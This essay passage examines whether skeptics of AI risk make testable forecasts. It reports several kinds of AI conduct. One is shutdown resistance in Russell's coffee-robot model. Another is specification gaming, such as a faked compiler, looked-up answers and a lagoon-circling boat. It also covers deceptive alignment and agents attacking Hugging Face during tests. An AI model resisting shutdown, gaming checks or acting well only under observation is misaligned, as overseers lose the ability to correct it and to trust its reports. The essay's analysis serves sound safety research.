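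Loosemore's prediction that a badly designed machine would repair itself has the form of a conditional forecast, which is the third step, though its condition may never be met. His charge of incoherence is on the first step, along with Müller and Cannon and the reply that a machine could know and not care. Cegłowski is on the second step because he says "likely".

None of these writers made a forecast that today's systems could clearly refute. The forecast that Pinker's text best supports, about understanding, does little to decide between him and Bostrom. Both expected very capable machines to grasp what people mean, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The forecast counts more against writers who described literal-minded machines. Loosemore quotes a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm about a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and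 a machine that reliably picks up unstated wishes counts against that picture. Pinker and Bostrom do disagree about whether machines will act on what they understand. Counting how often machines take shortcuts could favour one of them, but only if Pinker's side accepted a definition of intelligence that doesn't settle the question in advance.

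## Does "designers would build in safeguards" predict anything?

A skeptic can accept that a very intelligent machine might understand people and not care, and still expect its designers to make it care. Pinker relies on this expectation in passing, while Yann LeCun has built his whole case on it. In his talk slides, *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) described a system driven by a partly hardwired, partly trainable objective that makes it do what people want. He predicts both that engineers will include safeguards and that the safeguards will work, and evidence against one prediction may not count against the other.

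### Coffee, brakes and force fields

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. LeCun shared it on Facebook, where several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that exchange. Elliot Olds, an early commenter, used the idea of instrumental convergence to argue that a machine told to make money on the stock market would resist a shutdown even if it had not been given a drive to dominate.

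Stuart Russell said that a toy Markov decision process would prove the point. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and the rewards. In Russell's example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no built-in hatred or survival instinct.

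Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, asked him to respond. LeCun made five points.

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that penalise or forbid unwanted behaviour.
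3. They would have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appears.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. A virus can kill a person without being clever.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

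The last two points are fallbacks in case the safeguards fail. The fifth is the boldest statement in the exchange, since one defeat of a specialised defender by a general machine with similar resources would refute it. Chess offers some support: in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun mentions a $30 gadget that beats people at the game. But in chess, the opponent and the legal moves are known in advance. A machine sent to stop a rogue AI would first have to recognise that the AI had gone rogue, then block every way it could escape. LeCun proposed no contest that would test the claim.

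Zador doubted that attacking the person was the robot's best plan. He argued that people might retaliate, or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that switching off the person is the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

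LeCun then claimed that the behaviours Russell feared are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and the rest of his argument depends on this claim. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, but asked why we would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans and other non-social animals would try to dominate each other. That example is weak, because dominance may not be very useful to a solitary ape.

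Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot that can kill people without giving it priorities that rule this out. She said that value alignment, which means giving machines objectives that match human values, is a research challenge and not easy. Richard Mallah answered that an objective would need too many caveats for anyone to add them all explicitly, and that businesses have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time," when Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with our values.

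### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee and 0 for anything else, and there is a 0.1 chance that the person will switch it off on the way. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it first disables the person, its expected reward is 1, so Russell is right that this robot has an incentive to do so.

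Designers can add a safeguard term that subtracts a penalty p for disabling the person. A plan that disables the person then scores 1 − p, which is less than 0.9 whenever p is greater than 0.1. Designers who were unsure of the numbers could set p at 1,000, so LeCun is right about this robot too.

Zador's force field brings the problem back because it has the same effect as disabling the person, but the designers penalised only the attack. They can add a second penalty, but the robot might then lie to the person to get them to go home. The table gives the robot's expected reward for each plan, with penalties of 0.2.

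| Plan | No safeguard | Penalty on disabling the person | Penalties on that and on the force field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight for the coffee | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disable the person first | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Put a force field around the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Lie to the person so that they leave | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, if the chance of a shutdown is q and the coffee is worth R, every plan that prevents the shutdown needs a penalty above qR. The robot chooses the best plan that remains, so if the designers miss even one of these plans, it can still prevent the shutdown. The comparison with brakes fails because a planning machine, unlike a car, compares every plan it can think of, including those its designers forgot.

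In the same model, LeCun's first point holds because the robot has no more reward to protect once the coffee has arrived. The point is less reassuring for a robot that fetches coffee every morning, because it has a reason to stay on overnight to fetch the next day's coffee. Zador's point about retaliation depends on the probability f that an attack fails. If failure means no coffee, the attack scores 1 − f, so the risk of retaliation deters the robot only if f is above 0.1.

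Designers could give the robot a reward of 1 whenever someone switches it off, to compensate for the lost coffee. Going straight for the coffee would then score 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the same as any plan for preventing the shutdown. If lying or building force fields lowered the score even slightly, the robot would do best by going straight for the coffee. This one simple term covers plans that nobody has foreseen, so designers don't have to penalise plans one by one. But the reward has to be the right size. If it is 0.8, going straight for the coffee scores 0.98, and preventing the shutdown is attractive again. If it is 1.2, the robot does best by provoking someone into switching it off.

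So both sides can accept the arithmetic. They disagree about whether designers can list the bad plans in advance or, if not, add the missing terms before an unlisted plan does serious damage.

Neither side asked what share of the objectives that designers might plausibly write for a given robot would make preventing a shutdown its best option. Nor did they ask how often training would actually produce a robot that prevents one. Russell had described one objective that rewards preventing a shutdown, and his opponents had pointed out that designers could write objectives without this problem. Both statements would be true whether the share was 1 percent or 99 percent, so much of the exchange could not have changed anyone's mind.

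### "There will be mistakes"

LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard and wrote that "there will be mistakes", as there were when early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. Later in the thread he listed points he hoped both sides could accept: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objective functions must be updatable, and people must update them whenever bad effects emerge. He also wanted an easy way to train minor parts of the objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate children.

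The boat that circled its lagoon and the coding agent that faked a compiler don't contradict him, because he expected mistakes of that kind. He denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident, because such threats, he wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such". This position is more sensible than the remark about brakes suggests, but it is also much harder to test, because only a catastrophe would plainly refute it.

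LeCun gave his own employer, Facebook, as an example of successful correction. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook changed the objective after finding it was the wrong one. Capable engineers had therefore done what LeCun said only very stupid ones would do. Russell also argued that a platform that reaches billions of people for hours every day is super-powerful even if it isn't super-smart. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since side effects had emerged and the company had taken measures against them.

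The episode counts against LeCun's view of engineers and in favour of his view that people can repair a bad objective. It leaves out the harm done before the repair, which is roughly h × t if the objective does harm at a rate h and people take a time t to notice and replace it. LeCun was counting on this total staying tolerable as machines improve. Bengio, who closed the thread, worried that smarter agents exploit a misaligned objective more easily and that each failure does more harm, which leaves little time to react.

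Russell also offered a counterexample to the claim that existential threats need explicit design. He wrote that nobody set up fossil-fuel corporations to endanger humanity, but that they pursued a fixed objective, profit, foresaw global warming five decades ago, and outwitted everyone else. LeCun had already partly conceded this when he wrote that laws sometimes fail to correct the aims of corporations and governments, and that this is a much more immediate existential threat than AI. He still expected machines to be far easier to control than companies, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, while a company can only be bribed, taxed or punished.

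Russell wanted designers to make machines safe by giving up what he called the standard model, in which a machine optimises a fixed objective that it assumes it knows fully. Instead, the machine should be uncertain about what people want, and so leave alone anything whose value is unclear. In an invented example, a robot thinks that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Letting the owner stop the plan if it is bad is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working. That reason weakens if the owner often misjudges plans, and disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows best.

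Somebody has to build in this safeguard too. Russell and LeCun disagree more about whether the usual way of building AI, with corrections along the way, will produce safeguards than about whether safeguards are possible.

### Guardrails that nobody can change

LeCun has since developed his safeguard terms into a design called objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to meet given objectives within built-in guardrails. His main account of it is the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Steven Byrnes quotes the paper's passages on motivation at length in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

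1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A world model predicts the states that would follow from each possible course of action.
3. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, and lower numbers are better. Part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hardwired. Another part, the critic, learns to anticipate future costs.
4. The system searches for the course of action with the lowest total cost and carries it out.

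The intrinsic cost serves the same function as drives and instincts in animals. LeCun's examples include pain, hunger (for a robot, a low battery), curiosity, enjoyment of human company and discomfort at human suffering. In slides for an MIT talk, LeCun (2023) described guardrail objectives, unchangeable terms meant to ensure safety.

LeCun returned to the idea in August 2025, after fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Fortune, 2025). LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own plan. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes his recommendation to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give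 them, subject to guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, these guardrails included subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife.

The rule about the knife, like the penalty for disabling the person, covers one listed case, and a list of such rules does not cover cases that nobody foresaw. Empathy might cover those cases, but it is not a simple term, and somebody would have to say how to compute it.

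The design also fits badly with LeCun's 2019 answer, which relied on people being able to change a machine's objective as soon as something went wrong. In his 2022 paper, he says the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to external modification, to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. If people can change a guardrail, they can fix its gaps, but a thief, or the machine itself, might also remove it. LeCun could reconcile the two positions by having designers correct the guardrails in each new model, but a correction would then take as long as replacing the machines already in use. He could instead leave corrections to the parts that learn, but safety would then depend on training, which the hardwired module was supposed to make unnecessary.

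Bengio had already pointed to a related weakness in 2019. LeCun had suggested that if an AI could foil people's attempts to set its objective, people could build an equally powerful AI to set it for them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a discriminator that has stopped learning doesn't work. The first network ends up producing only the kind of output that the discriminator scores highest. This is specification gaming against a safeguard, and a hardwired cost is the same kind of safeguard because it doesn't learn either.

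### What would the objective say?

Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work, but he objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module. Some of the drives LeCun lists would make the problem worse. A robot that wants to avoid hunger and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply, and a curious robot has a reason to escape people who bore it. Designers could leave hunger out, but the system may not learn well without curiosity, and a wish to design a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

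The paper has only a few phrases about drives that would make the machine kind, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. Designers might record video through the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they feel joy, whether they are praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings. The designers would add up the first four, subtract the fifth, freeze the network, and use it as the robot's drive to be kind.

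Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, so that in their delirium they thank it for keeping the drip running. If every question has equal weight, the four good ratings could all be 10 and pain could be 0, for a total of 40. A pleasant afternoon at home, with invented ratings of 8, 9, 7 and 2, minus 1 for a stubbed toe, would total 25. Byrnes claims only that nothing in the design gives strong grounds for expecting the robot to avoid the heroin, not that it would certainly choose it.

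Training the network on more examples would help less than one might expect, because the robot itself searches for cases the network gets wrong. Byrnes describes a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and finds that certain odd textures raise the score far above anything in real life. The critic has the same weakness because it has learned from ordinary situations, and the search for the lowest-cost plan will favour any strange plan whose cost the critic greatly underestimates.

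Byrnes acknowledges that this is his own guess at a design that LeCun only sketched. He also thinks that a solution probably exists in principle, since most human brains contain one. LeCun's defenders can fairly say that a paper offering a vision leaves every component unfinished, not just this one. Byrnes replies that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and wrote only a few vague sentences about whether it would care about people, we would want that question answered before the rest of the work went ahead. Even if this standard is too strict, there is a problem for LeCun's 2019 claim. If simple terms make the dangerous behaviour easy to avoid, someone should be able to write them down for a machine more capable than a toy coffee robot.

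Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, proposed a specific safeguard in his 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Designers would choose admirable people who have died, have the AI learn about them from their biographies, and instruct it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. Davis offered this as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from killing or enslaving us, not as a complete ethics, and he accepted that it would require an AI with a very deep understanding of people.

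His rule avoids the problem of lists because it doesn't name any forbidden acts. It would probably rule out disabling the coffee robot's owner. It's less clear whether it would rule out a small lie that sends the owner home early, since many admirable people have told small lies. Engineers would also still face Byrnes's problem of making the machine obey its best estimate of what the dead would think, rather than a score that stands in for that estimate during training.

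### Why language models don't count

None of this applies directly to the AI systems in wide use, as LeCun himself insists. In February 2026 he and Bengio disagreed publicly about whether AI systems should have goals. Bengio was developing Scientist AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that gives truthful answers based on probabilities, has no goals of its own and does not try to please anyone. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces LeCun's reply that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but for the opposite reason: in his view, they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them and that must, by construction, respect their guardrails.

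A guarantee of this kind covers the goal as written, including any mistakes in it. The boat in CoastRunners also pursued only the goal its designers had given it.

LeCun exempts language models from his claim, which excludes most of the recent evidence about gaming. He did so early, which makes the exemption less suspect than if he had made it after seeing that evidence. In 2019 he told Russell that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous", because engineers train such systems in advance and they then carry out their task without regard to the objective. In his 2023 slides, he called language models uncontrollable and said that only a major redesign could fix them. In slides for a January talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model.

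The 2023 slides also contain an argument for the exemption. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37 percent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 percent of the time. The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that the model can never recover from a mistake. A coding agent violates the second assumption when it runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the faulty line. Because the argument is about accumulated blunders, it also doesn't explain the table of stored answers in Codex's fake compiler, which did exactly what was needed to pass the visible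 tests. Imitation explains such cases somewhat better, since people also cheat on tests.

The boundary of the exemption is unclear. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that some systems are no longer pure language models, because they generate many candidate answers and use a second component to pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of the search that real intelligence needs. The program that chose Codex's fake compiler did something similar. Its choice doesn't refute LeCun, because it had no world model or guardrails, but it did have an objective when it acted, which was the visible test score.

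He has also been less strict recently. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models can be fine-tuned not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He may have meant only that fine-tuning helps with chatbots. But if he thinks it is enough to make such systems safe, his claim covers them again, and experiments on whether training reduces gaming become relevant to it.

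LeCun's view of engineers never depended on the type of machine, so it needs no exemption. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the enclosures meant to contain OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, engineers at a leading company built poor safeguards for a very powerful system.

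### A forecast for a machine that does not exist

A fair reader can draw a conditional forecast from all this. If engineers build an objective-driven system that can plan in the real world, and design its guardrails with ordinary care, it will find few ways around them, and people will close each gap before it does serious harm. LeCun has not stated the forecast in these words. It reaches the third step of the four-step scale because his papers describe such a system well enough for people to recognise one.

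Its "if" part is not yet true. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's not going to happen next year." In *Learning Abstractions* he says the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

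Once such a system exists, LeCun's prediction can be tested by what happens after people correct its first mistakes. Those mistakes would not count against him, because he predicted mistakes. Suppose testers look for ways the system gets around its guardrails, the designers add terms to stop every one they find, and the testers start again. If the testers find 40, 15, 5 and 1 new workarounds over four rounds, the unforeseen cases are running out, as LeCun expects. If they find 40, 38, 41 and 36, the cases aren't running out, and Russell and Mallah were right about the caveats. It would count more heavily against LeCun if the system prevented its designers from adding terms, or if a gap caused grave harm before anyone had time to close it.

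Researchers could try a small version without waiting for AMI Labs. In the 2019 thread, LeCun said plenty of machines already invent new strategies to meet an objective in games and simple simulations. A team could put one of these machines in a simulated kitchen with a coffee machine, a person and an off switch. People who share LeCun's view could write the guardrails, people who share Russell's could choose the tasks, and each group could record beforehand how many new workarounds it expects in the fourth round.

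## Does "faulty systems would be caught before they mattered" predict anything?

LeCun expected designers to make mistakes and then correct them. Pinker, Rodney Brooks and others go further and expect people to find the mistakes early, while a faulty machine is still doing unimportant work. Their claim depends on companies testing their products, customers returning faulty ones, and regulators and courts punishing the makers. It allows for a program that circles a lagoon for points or fakes a compiler in a laboratory, because they expect that nobody will then put that program in charge of something important, such as a dam. Gaming by a system that already controls something important would count against the claim, but examples from research don't, however many there are.

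### Learning from accidents

Pinker thinks it absurd that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control "without testing how it works". As evidence, he says that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and design changes. He also argues that an AI would be powerless unless people worked to give it control of the physical world, which would leave them many chances to refuse.

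The 95 percent fall in deaths shows that Pinker is right that societies learn, but his premise is about testing before use, and much of his evidence is about correction afterwards. Cars became safer after crashes had killed a great many people and given engineers statistics to learn from. This worked because each crash killed only a few people and left everyone else free to study it. The record is a good reason to expect AI faults to decline if they are frequent, visible and individually small, but it is weak evidence about a fault that does enormous damage the first time anyone notices it.

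### Annoying machines come first

Brooks, who once ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, gave a reason to doubt that such a fault would surprise people. In MIT Technology Review in 2017, he accused pessimists of imagining the future the way Hollywood does, as today's world plus one new device. His example was the film *Bicentennial Man*, in which a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks expects any superintelligence to arrive in a world already full of slightly less intelligent machines. "Quite annoying" machines would come before "really grumpy" ones, and those would come before machines that were more belligerent but not yet evil. People would adjust the machines and their surroundings along the way, so the challenges "will not be sudden and unexpected".

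His series is about temperament, which has nothing to do with specification gaming. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already replied to an earlier essay of his in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), pointing out that a machine can do harm without malice.

Extended to gaming, Brooks's argument would be that minor gaming will come before disastrous gaming. That is plausible, but minor gaming warns people only if they notice it. A grumpy machine annoys its owner, but a machine that games its score appears to be doing well, as Codex's fake compiler did. Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained that when an objective depends on only k of n variables, a system that optimises it will often push the other n − k to extreme values. A tester who measures only the same k variables will see an excellent result, so an early warning requires someone to measure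 the variables the objective left out.

Brooks also argued that new technology spreads slowly. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s, and factories still depend on a type of controller introduced in 1968. Slow adoption would give people years to find faults. But in the same essay he explains that software is different because companies such as Facebook can easily withdraw a faulty version, so they release new features almost hourly. Coding agents spread more like Facebook features than like bombers, and withdrawing a faulty agent helps only if the damage can be undone.

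Elsewhere in the essay, Brooks complains that people describe future AI as so magical that no argument about it can be refuted. His own argument is easier to refute, since a severe failure with no milder forerunners would count against it. It isn't one of the dated predictions he has published. The word "unexpected" makes the argument hard to test, because researchers have already collected dozens of examples of gaming, and someone could point to one as a forerunner after almost any disaster. A fair test would require the same fault to have appeared in a similar product, and someone to have reported it in time for the makers to act.

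### A robot sent out for paper clips

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, developed the argument furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades to appear. They answer the paper-clip scenario in four steps.

1. Organisations give a new system unimportant work first.
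2. They let it make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably at that work.
3. A system that takes commands over-literally, or lacks common sense, fails at the unimportant work.
4. So it never reaches a position from which it could cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". An over-literal robot might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard this response as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, not a matter of luck. They also mention the boat agent, and write that training a system to maximise one objective over a long period is notorious for such results. But in the open-ended real world, they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous.

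They expect markets to do much of the filtering, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, and they leave its case open. The sample is small but fits their view that unsafe companies lose. But Uber's self-driving business failed only after one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

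A market will filter out a fault when the fault costs the company more than the repair. Suppose customers use a system a million times a year, one use in 1,000 goes wrong, and each failure does $500 of damage, for a total of $500,000 a year. If a repair costs $200,000 and the company pays for all the damage, it will make the repair. If 90 percent of the damage falls on other people, the company loses only $50,000 a year and may well leave the fault alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point and want regulation to make companies bear such costs. They cite social media as a case where market forces were arguably insufficient. People can usually tell whether a product failure caused a car crash, but they find it very hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm.

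They also limit the claim. They exclude military AI, and they concede that a company might be so large that its failure could bring down civilisation before it went bankrupt. They also say that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, which matters for any system that could do harm while its makers are still testing it.

### Can anyone build a capable machine with bad goals?

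Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a filter that would act even earlier. In a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he argued that the classic warnings assume engineers could finish a machine's abilities while neglecting its goals, when in practice they have to work on both together. His example was a house-cleaning robot. If engineers rewarded it only for removing dust, it might break the ornaments or injure the cat. They would conclude that it didn't work and would have nothing to sell until they found a better way to convey what householders want.

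Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments but did not dismiss the risk. His point is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible. His argument also gives a better reason than Pinker's to expect engineers to take care, because it relies on their wanting a working product rather than on their prudence.

The argument is strongest when a bad objective visibly ruins the product. Coding agents are a harder case, because companies sell very capable ones that sometimes fake their tests, and customers evidently still find them useful enough. MIRI argues that safety generally lags behind capability, and quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher on the reason. Fisher says that inventors first want to know whether something can be done at all, and that companies then tend to underinvest in security because it only makes the product work as it should, which gives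 them nothing extra to sell.

Garfinkel and Fisher can both be right. Engineers must fix a robot that breaks ornaments on every visit before they can sell it, but one that does so once in 10,000 visits may sell well, and fixing it becomes the kind of cost Fisher describes. So Garfinkel's argument implies that faults customers notice will shrink as products improve, but it gives much less reason to expect this of rare faults or of faults that make the product look better than it is.

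### Passing the test by gaming it

All these filters depend on someone judging how well a system performs, and that judgement is itself a score. If systems get more important work by scoring well on unimportant work, then a system that games its score will get more important work too.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case of this while explaining why hospitals are slow to adopt complex AI. The health-records company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so during testing it was partly relying on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, much as o3's code looked up an answer the scorer had already computed. Nothing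 suggests deception, but the tool scored well in a way its makers had not intended, and hospitals used it on patients.

The natural reply is that repeated use in varied settings exposes such tricks, as it did with Epic's tool. If each use exposes a fault with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses will expose it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

The reply that faulty systems would be caught before they mattered works very well against crude gaming. If a fault shows up once in 100 uses, 300 uses give a 95 percent chance of catching it. Codex's fake compiler would have been caught sooner, because it failed on every hidden program.

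Testing is less good at catching rare faults. By the same formula, a system that completes 300 errands perfectly may still fail once in 100. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million, its owners would need about three million faultless errands. Few organisations will run that many before trusting the system with something important.

The reply also depends on the system behaving in the trial as it will behave later. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for more than six years with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Varied use exposed the discrepancy, but only once researchers measured exhaust on ordinary roads. People wrote that software deliberately, whereas the worry about AI is that a system might learn to behave well whenever the stakes are low. Then p would be zero throughout the trial, and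 the formula would give zero however large n was.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its makers' aims until it has enough power to stop pretending. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception, and that defences such as better cybersecurity would remain in place if detection failed. Unlike the example of the robot on an errand, this argument depends on detection improving at least as fast as deception. Researchers could measure that by planting hidden faults in successive models and asking independent teams to find them. The essay gives no figure for how often such teams should succeed.

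The whole sequence of trials also takes time. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI will probably begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any calculation of what AI can't do irrelevant. If so, the system that ends up in charge may be very different from the one that passed the trials. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a more modest objection: AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will go on resembling earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and expect people to automate AI research by degrees. The two sides therefore disagree about the pace of AI progress as well as about testing, and a good record among today's products would not settle how much time people will have to test later ones.

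### A forecast about hospitals, banks and power grids

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Some are fairly specific, such as the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. They predict nothing as specific about gaming, so the details in the right-hand column below are invented, and other versions are possible.

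| Part of the forecast | Their wording | A version people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | "consequential decisions" | Systems in hospitals, banks, power grids and public transport that act without a person approving each step |
| Earlier trial | "reliable performance in less critical contexts" | The operator's written tests, then 1,000 supervised tasks without a serious fault |
| Severity | "catastrophic or existential harm" | At least ten deaths or $1 billion in damage |
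| Period | none | 2027 to the end of 2031 |

The derived forecast is that, in this period, no system that has passed such a trial will cause harm on that scale by gaming its objective. Ten deaths is far below what most people mean by a catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reject that threshold. They could also say they meant such failures would be rare, so one exception would not refute them.

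Other disagreements would be harder to settle afterwards. A coding agent that can alter a company's live customer database might count as consequential or as an office tool. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from models that were taking tests, so someone would have to decide whether a test counts as a deployment when it affects outsiders. "Reliable performance" is the vaguest term. If a trusted system does serious harm, a defender can say that it had never proved itself reliable. Unless people agree beforehand on what proof is enough, no failure could count against the claim.

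Five years without a disaster would not be strong evidence for the claim either, because many people who worry about AI expect the worst failures to come later, from more powerful systems. Suppose the chance of five years without a disaster is 98 percent if the filters work and 85 percent if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.15, which would hardly change anyone's mind. A disaster would have a ratio of 2/15, or about 0.13, and would count heavily against the claim.

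Smaller faults offer a quicker test. Independent auditors could randomly sample AI systems already doing important work, look for serious gaming that the operators had missed, and compare the number of faults they found with the number the operators had caught in the same systems before putting them to important use. If the operators had caught 95 of 100 known faults, the filters would be working roughly as the skeptics expect, whereas a count of 60 would mean they were failing badly. A decline in the share caught as systems become more capable would also be evidence against the claim. Auditors will miss some faults themselves, but random sampling at least avoids relying on whatever reaches the news.

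Pinker's premise about testing, Brooks's series of annoying machines and Garfinkel's argument all imply a direction, which is the second step of the four-step scale. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that any over-literal system would fail earlier tests reaches the third step, because it specifies a kind of system, an observation and a condition. That condition already holds, since organisations let AI systems make some decisions. The statement is therefore easier to test than LeCun's claim about guardrails, which concerns a machine nobody has built, or Pinker's and Mitchell's claims about intelligence, which a broad enough definition of intelligence can protect from any result. The part of the statement about catastrophe is harder to test, because only a catastrophe could plainly refute it.

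## Did any skeptic attach a date, a number or an experiment?

Most of the skeptics' arguments become testable only after a reader adds dates and thresholds, but a few skeptics supplied such details themselves. Rodney Brooks publishes dated predictions and publicly scores them every January. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, tried an experiment on GPT-4. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, listed warning signs. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose gave a numerical estimate of the risk of extinction, and a group of experienced forecasters gave probabilities for events before 2030. Few of these commitments concern specification gaming.

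### Fourteen entries on robots and AI

In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) complained that people underestimate how long new technologies take to spread after the first demonstrations. He made forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He first scored them on 1 January 2019.

Brooks uses three labels for his forecasts. "BY 2027" means that something will happen by 2027, so the forecast fails if the year passes without it. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, so the forecast fails only if the thing happens sooner, and it holds even if the thing never happens. "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. Ten of the 14 entries on robotics and AI carry a NET date, so he is mostly predicting slow progress.

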